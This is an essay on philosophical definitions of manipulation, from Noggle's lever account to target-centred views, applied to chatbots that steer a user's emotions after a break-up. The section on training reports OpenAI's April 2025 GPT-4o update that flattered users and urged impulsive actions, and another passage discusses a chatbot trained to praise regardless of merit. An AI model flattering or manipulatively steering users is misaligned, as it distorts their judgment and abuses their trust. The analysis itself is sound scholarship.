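# Definitions of manipulation and how they apply to AI systems that shape users' beliefs and emotions

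## What manipulation is contrasted with, and why chatbots raise the question

In ethics and political theory, "manipulation" usually means a kind of influence that is neither honest argument nor force. Philosophers disagree about how to define it more precisely. For a long time this disagreement mattered mainly to people who wrote about advertising, medical consent and political campaigns. It now also matters to companies that build chatbots, because a chatbot can talk with someone about her private life every day for months, and the company that trained it has some influence over the direction of those conversations.

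Suppose Lena has been through a break-up and talks about it every evening with a general-purpose chatbot. The chatbot's developer believes that people do better with support from other people, and has trained the chatbot to steer users toward that support. So it keeps bringing up her sister and the friends she has stopped answering. Is someone manipulating Lena?

These facts do not settle whether this is manipulation, and they leave open whether Lena knows about the training, whether she would mind, and what exactly the chatbot tells her about her sister. Even two people who agreed on all of that could reach different answers because they disagree about what manipulation is.

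Lena's developer has real counterparts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company teaches its models to encourage real-world connection when a conversation suggests emotional reliance. In the sample exchange, a user says they would rather talk to AI than to real people, and the model gives a friendly reply but adds that "you deserve connection with others too". OpenAI aims this at a small group, having estimated that around 0.15% of users active in a given week show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. Askell and Carlsmith ask for something milder and more general in *Claude's Constitution*, the written guidance that the AI company Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. Claude may give emotional support to a person who relies on it, while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

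Many people are in Lena's position. One in ten US adults use chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Among adults under 30, the figure is one in five, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), which draws on the same February survey. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) used a wider category and found that 27% of internet-using US adults use AI for any social or emotional purpose. Of those users, 39% had found AI's advice on romantic or sexual problems helpful.

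### Between persuasion and coercion

Most writers explain manipulation by comparing it with related kinds of influence. *Manipulation* (Todd 2013) begins with two people who want Valerie's money. Cody threatens to kill her unless she hands it over. Rick, a charity worker, points out what he takes to be her moral reasons to help people in need. Cody is attempting coercion, which is influence by force or by threats that leave no acceptable alternative. Rick is attempting rational persuasion, offering evidence and reasons that Valerie can weigh and reject. Neither is trying to manipulate her. Writers in this debate call Cody and Rick "influencers" and Valerie their "target". An influencer can also be an organisation or a system.

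Noggle's *Manipulation in Politics* (2021) treats persuasion, coercion, physical force and manipulation as forms of power, in the sense that each can get people to do what they would not otherwise do. He thinks the first three are fairly easy to describe roughly, but manipulation is hard to distinguish from persuasion in some cases and from coercion in others.

The clear cases of manipulation, which fall between giving reasons and using coercion, vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), also by Noggle and revised in March 2026, describes a case in which Tonya plans to do Y and Irving wants her to do X. Giving her reasons has failed, and Irving is unwilling to use coercion or force. The entry lists ten tactics he could still use. For example, he could exaggerate the advantages of X, make Tonya feel guilty for preferring Y, or nag her. He could also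 make her doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on his, or let her know that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship if she does Y.

These tactics seem to have little in common. Exaggeration works by giving Tonya a false belief. Nagging can work without one, by wearing her down even though she knows what Irving wants. The threat to sulk attaches a penalty to Y, which brings it close to coercion, though most people could bear the penalty. Making her doubt herself, which people now call gaslighting, damages her trust in her own reasoning as well as her view of X and Y. Whether making her feel guilty is manipulative depends on the details. If Y is seriously immoral, perhaps Tonya ought to feel guilty, and Irving may not be manipulating her.

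Not everything in the gap counts as manipulation. Todd's example is a man who wears cologne on a date. He gives his date no reasons and makes no threats, yet few people would call him a manipulator. Todd offers two explanations. Wearing cologne takes no special knowledge of the other person, and anyone who agrees to go on a date knows that people do this sort of thing. Neither explanation fits Lena's case well, because her chatbot has heard weeks of confidences and chatbots are too new for users to have a settled sense of what to expect from them.

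Manipulation also has to be distinguished from coercion. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, gives good reasons not to class all open and effective pressure as coercion. Coercion typically excuses the person who gives in to it. But drug companies send attractive sales representatives to flatter doctors with attention, and hardly anyone would say that those doctors had been coerced into writing their prescriptions. The doctors know exactly why the representatives are there, and the flattery works anyway, which Cohen infers from the companies' willingness to keep paying for it.

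"Manipulation" can also mean changing someone's situation rather than their mind. In an example from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, a psychiatric clinic turns a man away, so he climbs a water tower and makes a scene. The police talk him down, take him back and suggest that the clinic admit him, and it does. He has changed what the police believe, but he has mostly changed the admitting officer's situation. Noggle calls these psychological and situational manipulation. A chatbot like Lena's can act only through conversation, so the psychological kind is at issue here.

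### Manipulation and deception

Some philosophers think that all manipulation is deception. Radim Bělohrad, for instance, argues that manipulators always conceal their real aims. Others treat deception as one kind of manipulation, the kind that works by causing a false belief. Cohen rejects both views and argues that manipulation and deception merely overlap.

Cohen illustrates manipulation without deception with a mother who, in a quarrel over a trifle that is none of her business, reminds her daughter of all the hardship she went through in raising her. The daughter sees through the tactic, but it still works on her. His more contentious example is a company that makes its tranquilizers blue because people associate blue with calm. Buyers come to believe, falsely, that the pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones, although the company has told them nothing untrue. This example works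 only if a colour cannot mislead in the sense relevant to deception. The guilt trip does not depend on that premise, and it is enough to show that manipulation can happen in the open.

The case for deception without manipulation is weaker. In Cohen's example, a passerby asks a man in a foul mood whether a street leads to the market, and the man answers "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. He lies, but he does not engage with the passerby's psychology or involve him in any scheme. In a similar case that Todd adapts from Rudinow, a man at a fork in the road sends drivers bound for Pinsk to Minsk because he earns a dollar for every car that ends up there. Todd suspects that we hesitate to call this manipulation because the trick relies only on the general fact that people trust directions from strangers. Both arguments rest on competent speakers' intuitions about the word "manipulation". Someone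 who defines manipulation as inducing a faulty mental state (a false belief, misplaced attention, an unfitting emotion, an irrational desire) can count both lies as manipulation with little difficulty.

Another of Cohen's examples resembles Lena's situation. Nicole is about to buy a shelf she needs when she remembers that her neighbour Isaac, who has felt worthless since a stroke, used to be proud of his carpentry and is fond of her. She asks him to make the shelf instead, in order to help him. Cohen considers this manipulation because she plays on Isaac's vanity and his fondness for her. It is not deception, because she does need the shelf and neighbours do not owe each other an account of their motives. Keeping quiet about a motive would be deceptive only if there were a clear expectation, a promise or a professional duty to reveal it.

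If Cohen is right, a chatbot could manipulate Lena for her own good using only true sentences, and checking its replies for accuracy would not reveal it. Whether its developer also deceives her by not telling her about the training depends on whether the company's relationship to her is more like a neighbour's or a doctor's.

### Two questions, and several grades of wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry separates the identification question (which influences are manipulative) from the evaluation question (when manipulation is wrong, and why). Some philosophers define manipulation by what the influencer thinks is right for the target, others by the target's own reasons or will, and others by how the influence works. A minority doubt that a definition exists. Cohen, one of them, argues in a later book chapter, *An Elusive Concept* (2025), that no combination of persuasion, deception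 and coercion yields a good theory of manipulation.

How we define manipulation limits what we can say about whether it is wrong, and vice versa. If manipulation is all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and it is always wrong, then the man with the cologne is doing wrong, and so is everyone else who influences people by means other than argument or coercion. So either the definition is too broad or manipulation is not always wrong.

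The severity varies, and the entry shows this with a harder version of the Irving and Tonya example. Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is the FBI interrogator who has to find it.

- If manipulation is *absolutely* wrong, Irving may not play on her fears whatever happens to the city. Few philosophers accept this.
- If it is *pro tanto* wrong, it is always wrong in one respect, but other considerations can outweigh that. Irving may go ahead. If he could learn the location by some cleaner method, though, he ought to use it.
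- If it is *prima facie* wrong, there is a presumption against it which some situations cancel. Where they do, nothing wrong remains, and Irving has no moral reason even to look for a cleaner method.

The last two views can be combined, and Marcia Baron has defended roughly that position. On the combined view, playing on an audience's emotions in a theatre or wrong-footing an opponent in a game is not wrong at all. In other cases the presumption against manipulation stands, and it is pro tanto wrong. Writers do not use these labels uniformly. Todd calls manipulation prima facie wrong if it needs an excuse or a justification, which is compatible with either of the milder views.

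The choice between them matters most when the influencer means well. Few if any philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms the target. So if Lena's developer is manipulating her, and manipulation is pro tanto wrong, a good outcome does not fully absolve the company, which still had a reason to look for another way to help.

Most philosophers avoid defining manipulation as wrongful influence, although this would be simpler and would parallel how one might define murder as wrongful homicide. Allen Wood argues that a word like "manipulation" is more useful in moral reasoning when it refers to facts that give us grounds to condemn an act. If the definition already included the condemnation, Lena's friends would have to decide whether the developer had wronged her before they could say whether it had manipulated her, and the word would then add nothing. The interrogator is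 also a difficulty for such a definition, because what he does looks like manipulation and also looks justified.

Baron holds that a good theory of manipulation should explain why people commonly disapprove of it, and a wholly neutral definition may not. But a theorist can meet this requirement without making wrongness part of the meaning, by defining manipulation through some feature, such as deception, that we have independent reason to think bad.

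### How a chatbot comes to push one way

Nobody writes the chatbot's replies to Lena line by line, but up to three parties influence the direction they take: the developer, which trains the model; the operator, a business that builds a product on it (sometimes the same company); and the user, who talks to it. Much of that direction comes from training on ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes responses to a prompt, and the company scores them against a set of reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals reflect whether users like the answer, and this can go wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that had been trained with an added signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their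 doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had not intended this, attributed it to several changes acting together, and began to withdraw the update within three days. Developers also write down how they want a model to behave and train it toward that description. Askell and Carlsmith state that the constitution's content directly shapes Claude's behaviour, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes that company's equivalent as a target to train toward and evaluate against. Operators then add their own instructions within limits that the developer sets, and under the constitution, Claude should assume that the user may not be able to see them. (OpenAI's documents call operators "developers".) So the replies might keep returning to Lena's sister because the developer wanted them to, because people had rated similar replies highly, or because an operator had asked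 for it, and Lena could not tell which from what she sees on her screen.

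## The view that manipulation depends on what the influencer thinks is right for the target

On the influencer-centred account, the people behind the chatbot are manipulating Lena if they are trying to move her away from what they think she ought to believe and feel. If they are trying to bring her closer to it, they are not manipulating her, even if they are wrong about what she ought to believe and feel. Much of the recent philosophical work on manipulation either builds on this account or tries to replace it.

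### Levers and their ideal settings

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) starts with eight cases he expects most people to call manipulation. A swindler claims to be a police officer and talks someone into withdrawing her savings. A charity fails to mention how much of its income goes to salaries and fund-raising. In *Othello*, Iago feeds Othello misleading evidence that his wife Desdemona is unfaithful. He also inflames Othello's jealousy, which Noggle counts as a separate case. A car advertiser hints, without lying outright, that the car will make its owner young and attractive. Satan reminds Christ, who is fasting in the wilderness, that he is hungry and could turn the stones into bread. A man sulks until his friend gives in. In a story about B. F. Skinner, the psychologist known for his work on conditioning, his students pay attention only when he steps toward the door, and he ends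 up lecturing from the hallway.

Satan tells Christ nothing false, so deception can't be what all eight cases have in common. Noggle suggests that in each one, someone is trying to lead another person astray. He pictures belief, desire and emotion as three levers in the mind, each with an ideal setting. To act manipulatively is to try to move one of another person's levers away from its ideal setting. Hardly anyone's levers start at the ideal, so the test is whether the influencer is trying to move them further from it.

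Beliefs should be true, so every lie is an attempt to move this lever the wrong way. But people can reason badly from true beliefs if they attend to the wrong ones. Noggle therefore adds that a person should attend to a belief if, and only if, it is true and relevant to her situation. Red herrings violate this ideal, as does burying someone in details so that she misses the one that matters, or the charity's silence about its overheads. Iago violates it by getting Othello to treat a misplaced handkerchief as evidence, when Othello would normally have given it little thought.

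A person's desires should match what she believes she has most reason to do. Christ believes that he has most reason to keep fasting, and Satan tries to give him a stronger desire to eat. If Satan had succeeded, Christ would have acted against his own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. The case of Skinner's students is slightly different, because they gave Skinner a desire to move toward the door without giving him any belief that there was a reason to go there.

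The ideals for emotions are more complicated. An emotion should rest on true beliefs, which Othello's jealousy does not. It should also suit the occasion. In one of Noggle's examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Some sadness would be appropriate, but Paul, who dislikes Mary, tries to make Peter angry with her. Because emotions direct attention, they should also make things stand out only as much as those things matter to the situation, an idea Noggle takes from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa.

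Noggle uses this last ideal to explain sulking. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn, but Hansel sulks. He is playing on her sympathy so that his preference will weigh more with her than it should under their agreement. He isn't trying to change her beliefs about what he wants, because she already knows. In another example, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. What Jack tells Jill about the layoffs at her company may be true, but he brings them up because she is easier to bully when she is anxious.

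Noggle does not count the same methods as manipulation when they move a lever toward its ideal setting. Someone who vividly describes starving children because she thinks her listener cares too little about them is using moral persuasion. A psychologist who conditions a patient to want what the patient already believes he has reason to want is providing therapy. Noggle therefore thinks that any list of inherently manipulative techniques will be mistaken.

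So whether Lena's chatbot manipulates her depends on more than its appeal to her feelings about her sister. If the people who trained it think she gives too little attention to a relationship that matters to her, and they want her to give it the attention it deserves, then by their own standards they are not leading her astray.

### Whose ideals set the standard

The phrase "by their own lights" makes this an influencer-centred account, which needs a defence. Noggle considers three standards for the ideal settings: what is objectively ideal, what the target thinks is ideal for her, and what the influencer thinks is ideal for the target.

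He abandons objective ideals because nobody has a procedure for working out which facts are relevant to a situation, and because reasonable people disagree about whether something calls for anger or only annoyance. He doubts that there is an objective standard for appropriate emotion. This is the weakest step in the argument. Reasonable people also disagree about which wages are fair, but that doesn't make a wage fair whenever the employer thinks it is.

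Noggle's two positive arguments for the influencer's standard are better. The first is a parallel with lying. If I tell you that a bridge is closed when I believe it is open, I have lied, even if the bridge is in fact closed. Someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is wrong but is not lying. Since lying seems to be a form of manipulation, Noggle wants the two concepts to work in the same way. If manipulation depended on the facts, someone who said only what she believed to be true and relevant might still have manipulated her listener. For symmetry, he then extends the point from beliefs to desires and emotions.

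Noggle's second argument is that it makes little sense to forbid people to manipulate each other if they can't tell when they are doing it. An influencer may not know what the target considers ideal, or what is really true and appropriate, but she does know what she herself thinks would be ideal for the target.

The target's opinion of the influence therefore doesn't determine whether it is manipulative. In a case that Noggle adapts from a referee, two rivals for a third person's affection have dinner with that person. One rival, a chemist, tends to ruminate about his work at the table, which annoys the person he is trying to impress. The other rival mentions a new finding in his field to start him ruminating. The chemist may be grateful for the information, but his rival has manipulated him, because she wanted to distract him from what she took to be the situation at hand.

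We can now state the account semi-formally, in a way that also covers its competitors. Call the influencer A and the target R, and let R's attitudes include her beliefs, desires and emotions. Then:

> A manipulates R if A intends R's attitudes to end up further from standard S than they otherwise would.

The word "otherwise" matters because A might only want to stop R's attitudes from improving, for example by keeping her from hearing something that would correct a false belief. And since Noggle is defining an attempt, A need not succeed. What divides the rival accounts is the choice of S:

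- On the influencer-centred account, S is what A thinks ideal for R.
- On the target-centred account, R's own ideals or will determine S.
- On the objective account, S depends on the reasons R really has, whatever A and R think.

The choice affects ordinary cases. Suppose a man sincerely believes that his elderly mother's lodger is dangerous, and works on her fears until she throws the lodger out. In fact the lodger is harmless. The man thinks that his mother ought to be afraid, so on the influencer-centred account he has not manipulated her. On the objective account he has, since she had no reason for fear. On the target-centred account it depends on her. If she believes that nobody should fear a person without evidence, he has moved her away from her own ideal. If she believes that a mother should share her son's suspicions, perhaps he hasn't. (For this to work, the last two accounts have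 to look at the state that A is trying to bring about, whether or not A realises that it falls short of S.)

Claudia Mills had a similar idea at about the same time. In a passage from a 1995 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she describes a manipulator as someone who offers "bad reasons, disguised as good, or faulty arguments, disguised as sound" and knows that they are bad. So Mills, too, uses the influencer's standard, and her account nearly coincides with Noggle's where manipulation works through beliefs. Noggle credits Mills but points out that manipulators don't always offer reasons, as when Skinner's students conditioned him. Mills could perhaps say that a sulker presents his bad mood as a reason to give in, but it is hard to see how she could say something similar about conditioning.

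### Two meanings of "ideal for the target"

"What A thinks ideal for R" can mean either the attitudes that A thinks R *should have*, because they are true, rational or fitting, or the attitudes that A thinks would make R's life *go well*. These are often the same, since people usually do better with true beliefs and emotions that fit the facts. But when A tells R a kind lie, A thinks R will be better off with a false belief.

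Suppose Lena's sister tells her that her former partner cried when he packed his things. The sister knows this is false, but she thinks Lena will sleep better if she believes he minded. If "right for Lena" means what the sister thinks Lena should believe because it is true, this is manipulation. If it means what the sister thinks would make Lena's life go well, it isn't, because she is moving Lena toward that standard. The results can be reversed when the remark is true. Suppose the former partner tells Lena, accurately and in order to hurt her, how soon he met someone else. He may think she ought to know this and feel sad about it, but he also thinks she will be worse off for it. He is manipulating her if "right for Lena" has the second meaning, but if it has the first, he is cruel without being manipulative.

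Noggle must have the first meaning in mind. His ideals are truth, relevance, rationality and fit, none of which refers to the target's welfare. He also says that manipulating belief by assertion is coextensive with lying, and a lie told out of kindness is still a lie. In a footnote he considers someone who induces a bad state of mind in another person as a step toward a better one. He calls this benevolent or paternalistic manipulation, and says that whether it is permissible depends partly on how important the final state is and how bad the intermediate state is. A kind purpose can therefore help justify an act of manipulation, but the act is still manipulation.

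This fits his explanation of why manipulation is wrong. Rational agents aim to have true beliefs, to reason from what is relevant and to act on their conclusions, and Noggle thinks that having appropriate emotions is part of being a moral agent. Someone who tries to make another person fall short of these aims fails to respect her as a rational and moral being. Lena's sister fails to respect her in this way, even if Lena sleeps better.

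If S were the target's welfare, no influencer who sincerely meant well could ever manipulate anyone, and the long-running dispute about whether well-meant deception is manipulative would be over before it began. But the phrase "good for the target" slips easily into discussions of this account, and some of the objections to it are stronger on one meaning than on the other. (Anne Barnhill has proposed an amendment that brings in the target's self-interest explicitly.)

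### The sincere racist and the sulking child

Noggle acknowledges that some unpleasant people don't count as manipulators on his account. A racist who tries to frighten his listeners about another group isn't manipulating them if he thinks that the danger is real and that they ought to be afraid, because he is moving their emotions toward what he believes is right. A cynical politician who said the same things without believing them would be manipulating his listeners.

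Noggle answers that manipulation is only one vice among many. We can still condemn the sincere racist for his racism, and his conduct may even be worse than the pretender's, because he really holds those beliefs. Noggle also thinks the two call for different responses. Racism needs refutation and education, which would do nothing for someone who never believed what he was saying.

This answer is reasonable in the racist's case, since we have another word for what is wrong with him. The sulking child is a harder case. Children often sulk to get attention, and many believe they are entitled to it because they have an inflated idea of how much their troubles should matter to others. Noggle concludes that such a child does not act manipulatively, and he says the same about adults with the same inflated idea of themselves. But one of his eight cases was an adult who sulks when he doesn't get his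 way. To count that case as manipulation, Noggle has to assume that the man knows he is claiming more than his due. This means that if two men sulked in the same way, only the one with the more accurate view of himself would be a manipulator.

Gillian Brock put a similar case to Noggle, about an advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion but sincerely believes in the product. Noggle replied that the advertiser's sincerity makes the influence non-manipulative, though he wondered whether any such advertisers exist. The case matters more for chatbots than for advertisers. A developer may sincerely believe that users ought to feel warmly toward its chatbot. On this account, such a developer can encourage that warmth without manipulating anyone, provided that the developer's beliefs are the ones that count, which is disputable where a model's habits come from training.

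### Werner's school principal and Egon

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, argues that Noggle's example of the racist seems tolerable partly because of whom we imagine him talking to. He might be frightening people he regards as his own, whom he does care about in a misguided way. Werner's racist is a school principal who talks down to a student from an oppressed group he considers inferior. He wants her to feel insecure and afraid because he thinks fear is the right thing for her to feel and will remind her of her place. On the influencer-centred account, he probably isn't manipulating her, because he is moving her emotions toward what he sincerely believes to be their proper state.

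Werner accepts that intuitions about this version may vary, and offers a harsher one in which the principal also uses his tone of voice to stop the student from thinking clearly. This resembles what the philosopher Jason Hanna regards as a paradigm of manipulation. But if the principal thinks that a student like her should obey him without thinking, he still isn't moving her away from his ideal for her.

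Werner's most extreme case is Egon, who values only the satisfaction of his own desires. He thinks other people's beliefs, desires and emotions ought to be whatever serves him best at the time. He lies, threatens and plays on people's feelings. But as long as he acts in his own interest, the state he wants people in is always the one he considers ideal for them, so by his own standards he never leads them astray and, on this view, never manipulates them.

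A defender of Noggle can answer part of this objection with a distinction Werner draws between general norms, such as the norm that beliefs should be true, and the application of those norms to a particular person and situation. Werner suspects that Noggle was mainly worried about disagreements over application. If so, the account could fix the general norms and leave only their application to the influencer. Egon's lies would then be manipulation, since he knows that what he is saying is false, and his opinion that other people ought to believe falsehoods would not matter. But this reply doesn't help with emotions. If Egon believes that his wishes really are the most important thing in every situation, he will think that other people's guilt and sympathy are fitting whenever they make people serve him. The account would then not count him as manipulating those emotions, just as it doesn't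 count the sulking child. Nor would it count the principal as manipulative, since he thinks that fear is the fitting response to his group's superiority.

Werner considers the reply that Egon has a clinical condition and so tells us little about ordinary life. He answers that Egon is only the far end of a spectrum, because most people's ideas of what is good for others lean toward what is convenient for themselves. All along this spectrum, the more self-absorbed someone is and the less he tries to understand the people around him, the harder the account makes it to call him a manipulator, although one would expect the opposite.

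Alternatively, one could say that people like Egon aren't manipulating anyone, because manipulation requires a guilty mind and they lack one. Werner answers that people have some responsibility to overcome their own bias, and that failing to do so may be part of being manipulative. He also points out that requiring a guilty mind doesn't commit anyone to the influencer-centred account, on which knowingly leading someone astray is both necessary and sufficient for manipulation. A philosopher could require a guilty mind and add further conditions.

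Werner relies most on a different kind of case, which counts as manipulation under the account but doesn't seem to be manipulation. Suppose the principal slips into professional habits one day and treats the student with respect, giving her useful information, though he still thinks it would be better for her to remain uneducated. Or suppose Egon, in a weak moment, is kind to someone, painfully aware that this takes her away from the state he considers ideal. Werner thinks the account implies that both men are manipulating people by treating them decently.

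The example of the principal is less damaging than he suggests, because the definition requires an intention, and a man who acts out of habit may realise that the student will end up further from his ideal without intending it. Egon's case, however, can be changed so that the objection succeeds. Suppose that pity moves him to tell a woman the truth about an investment so that she will stop trusting him. He intends her to lose her trust, and he thinks that she ought to keep it. He therefore meets the definition, unless we hold him to the general norm that beliefs should be true, whatever he thinks of that norm. The same reply counted his lies as manipulation, but it makes part of the standard independent of what the influencer thinks.

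### Taking the target's standpoint

The influencer-centred account makes manipulation hard for others to detect, as Noggle concedes. If Smith makes Jones very angry, we can't say whether he manipulated her until we know how angry he thought she should be, how angry he thought she already was, and what effect he expected to have. Noggle concludes that it would be better to encourage people to examine their own intentions than to set up a system of blame. The philosopher Kate Manne has noted that this difficulty mirrors the one that led Noggle to reject the target's standard, under which the influencer might not know whether she was manipulating anyone.

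In a 2018 article on nudges, which Werner discusses, Noggle proposed using a person's own ideals to decide whether that person is guilty of acting manipulatively. For questions of public policy, such as whether doctors should be allowed to nudge their patients, he suggested that objective criteria might be better. Werner objects that this approach leaves two concepts with no systematic link between them. It also does nothing to help ordinary people who want to know whether a friend or colleague has manipulated them.

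Werner argues that the account also fails as a guide for people who want to avoid manipulating others, where it might be expected to do better than as a tool for judging other people. Such a person has to be true to the ideals she herself endorses (the endorsement requirement) and work out what is ideal for somebody else (the identification requirement). Werner thinks these requirements conflict. If the would-be influencer asks what she would want in the target's place, with her own character and values, she learns little about someone with different needs and commitments. If she asks what she would want with all of the target's traits and values, she is no longer applying her own ideals, and the account becomes very close to a target-centred one.

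Werner thinks a plausible version has to lie somewhere in between, and that Noggle's account gives no way to determine where. Determining that would require a view about what is really ideal for the target, which the account was designed to avoid. Werner compares the problem to deciding whether a book is a biography of David Hume. If nothing in the book matches Hume's life and much of it matches the author's own youth, we would doubt that it was about Hume, however sincerely the author believed it was. Similarly, the principal's beliefs about what is good "for" the student might be beliefs about his own power.

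Werner says that an influencer who wants to avoid manipulation must seriously try to work out what is ideal for the particular person she is influencing. She should allow for differences between her situation and interests and the target's, remember the limits of her own knowledge, and be willing to discuss the target's reasons openly with that person. He admits that this list is only a sketch.

How much this matters depends on which meaning of "ideal" we use. If the standard is the target's welfare, the influencer has to know a lot about her. If the standard is what she should believe, the influencer at first seems to need to know less, because whether Lena's sister is angry with her doesn't depend on Lena's values. But which facts are relevant to Lena's decisions, and how much grief is fitting after a break-up, depend heavily on what she cares about. A developer that writes one policy for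 millions of users can hold sincere views about how much people in general should rely on their friends, but it can't have a view about how much Lena should rely on hers unless its model learns enough about her.

### Pressure and akrasia

The accounts that Noggle and Mills proposed in the 1990s work best when the influencer tricks the target. They fit plain pressure, such as Irving's nagging, less well. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure would not explain why we use one word for both.

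Noggle (2020), in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, or against their own better judgment. His book *Manipulation* (2025) develops this idea into the Mistake Account, which defines manipulation as influence that operates by inducing a mistake. A trick induces a faulty mental state, while pressure induces an akratic choice. When Tonya gives in to the nagging, she still thinks that Y is better, even if it means a few more days of nagging. She does X because the relief is immediate. The account also distinguishes manipulation from coercion. If Irving threatened to burn down her house, giving in would be the sensible choice, so he would be coercing her without relying on a mistake.

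In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen doubts this view, borrowing the example of a couple who disagree about a family camping trip. While they are still discussing it, one of them asks the children who wants to go camping, and the children cheer. The other parent now judges, correctly, that it is better to go than to disappoint them. Cohen thinks this is clearly manipulation by pressure, even though the parent who gives in has made no mistake and has not acted against his better judgement.

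Noggle could reply that this is situational manipulation, which his 1996 paper explicitly set aside, rather than psychological manipulation. Cohen considers this restriction artificial because the two kinds blend into each other and much of the current debate is about changes to people's surroundings. Cohen is probably right about ordinary usage.

Another of Cohen's examples involves only conversation. You are hesitating between two options, and a friend can see that you will eventually choose *x*, which is clearly the better one by your own standards. She is worried that *x* will disappear, so she rushes you until you are anxious and irritated and shout that you will take it. Cohen regards this as manipulation, even though you chose what you thought best and so did not act akratically. The Mistake Account might still cover the case through your emotions. If your friend made you more anxious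 than she thought the decision warranted, she induced an unfitting emotion, and the 1996 account of levers can explain what she did. This explanation is not available if she thought your anxiety was proportionate to the risk of losing *x*.

Another of Cohen's examples, aimed at the original account, involves no trick of the usual sort and little pressure. Daphne wants Gabby to choose D, which would benefit Daphne, and Gabby is indifferent between D and the alternative, A. Daphne gives her good arguments for B, then for C, and finally for D, as each step comes to seem natural. Gabby reasons well throughout and ends up with something she never objected to, but she has been used in a plan she knew nothing about. Whether this refutes Noggle depends on what Daphne thinks is relevant. His ideal for beliefs also covers omissions, so if Daphne thinks Gabby ought to consider Daphne's stake in D, and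 hides it, she is leading Gabby astray. If Daphne sincerely thinks her stake is irrelevant, Noggle has to say that she did not manipulate Gabby, and many people will agree with Cohen that she did.

Werner observes that the 2020 version of the Mistake Account seems neutral about whose standard determines what a mistake is, although Noggle presents it as an extension of his earlier view. But akrasia is by definition acting against one's own better judgement, so it depends on the target's standard. Suppose Lena thinks it would be better to wait a month before phoning her sister, and the chatbot raises the subject every evening until she phones just to be done with it. The developer may sincerely believe that phoning was right, but Lena acted against her own better judgement. If the developer was counting on that, it was relying on a mistake even by the standard Noggle set for desires in 1996.

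## The view that manipulation depends on the target's own reasons, interests or will

On the influencer-centred account, Egon can't manipulate anyone, because what counts as leading people astray depends on his own opinion. The obvious remedy is to judge him by something he doesn't control. Philosophers have proposed the quality of the target's deliberation, her reasons, her interests and her will.

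### Worse deliberation and untracked reasons

Jason Hanna defines at least some kinds of manipulation as the "intentional use of nonrational means of influence" that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This definition excludes honest argument, even for a false conclusion, because argument is a rational means of influence. It also excludes nonrational influence that helps people think. A picture of diseased lungs may tell a smoker nothing new, but if it gets her to take seriously a danger she had been ignoring, it improves her deliberation.

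Hanna's definition rightly counts Werner's school principal as manipulative in the version where he uses his tone of voice to stop the student from thinking clearly. He chose a nonrational means, and she deliberates worse than she would have otherwise. His belief that she should obey without thinking excuses him on the influencer-centred account, but not on Hanna's. Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in Politics and Public Policy*, complain that many philosophical accounts overlook how far actual people fall short of the rational ideal. Hanna's definition allows for this because it compares the student's deliberation with how she would otherwise have deliberated, so it can still apply if she wasn't reasoning well to begin with. The definition fits plain lies less well, since someone who believes a good lie may reason from it without error.

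Moti Gorin defines manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons", and adds that this need not bypass or subvert the target's rationality. Gorin's working draft *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation* shows why the addition matters with an example. After a worrying performance review, Carlos tells his boss, Lucinda, at the office party that her reorganisation of the company's distribution system was brilliant. He believes this, but he would have said it even if he had thought her incompetent, because he only wants her to like him. Lucinda acquires no false belief about her work, and it's hard to find fault with her reasoning. Gorin can still fault the compliment, because Carlos would have given it whether or not she deserved it.

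A chatbot could do the same thing. If it was rewarded for praise in training, it may truthfully praise a good letter Lena has written to her sister, but it would have praised a bad one too. Whether a model can *deliberately* fail to track reasons is a separate question. Gorin's definition may be too broad, though, because a defence lawyer would argue for her client whatever the evidence, and few people think every sound closing speech is manipulative.

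### Using someone's own agency against her

Massimo Renzo also defines manipulation in terms of the target's reasons, as intentionally interfering with people's efforts "to adequately respond to their reasons for action" in order to make them fall short. People can fall short by failing to do what they have reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. Renzo (2021), in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, illustrates both with a dispute about anti-discrimination policies at an office. You might exploit a colleague's insecurity to make him oppose the policies, or you might persuade him to support them only because it will impress the boss. In the second case he does the right thing and probably benefits, so a definition based only on his action or his interests would not cover this case. Renzo's does, because the boss's approval isn't what makes the policies worth supporting.

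Renzo also thinks a manipulator has to work through the target's own deliberation. Getting someone drunk or hitting her on the head stops her from responding to her reasons, but neither is manipulation. Tom Sawyer's friends, by contrast, decide for themselves to spend the afternoon painting a fence, because Tom pretends to enjoy it.

The phrase "in order to" causes trouble for this account. In one of Renzo's cases, Al dislikes Clint and gives Bianca overwhelming but misleading evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb. In another version, Al sincerely and reasonably believes that Clint is about to do so. Bianca ends up with the same false belief in both, but only the first Al manipulates her, and Renzo can explain this by what each Al intends. But the man who frightens his mother about her harmless lodger thinks she has excellent reason to be afraid, so he isn't aiming to make her fall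 short of her reasons. If Renzo requires that aim, the son doesn't count as a manipulator, and the verdict again depends on the influencer's opinion. If it is enough to intend something that is in fact a shortfall, the sincere Al counts as a manipulator too, unless something about his method excuses him.

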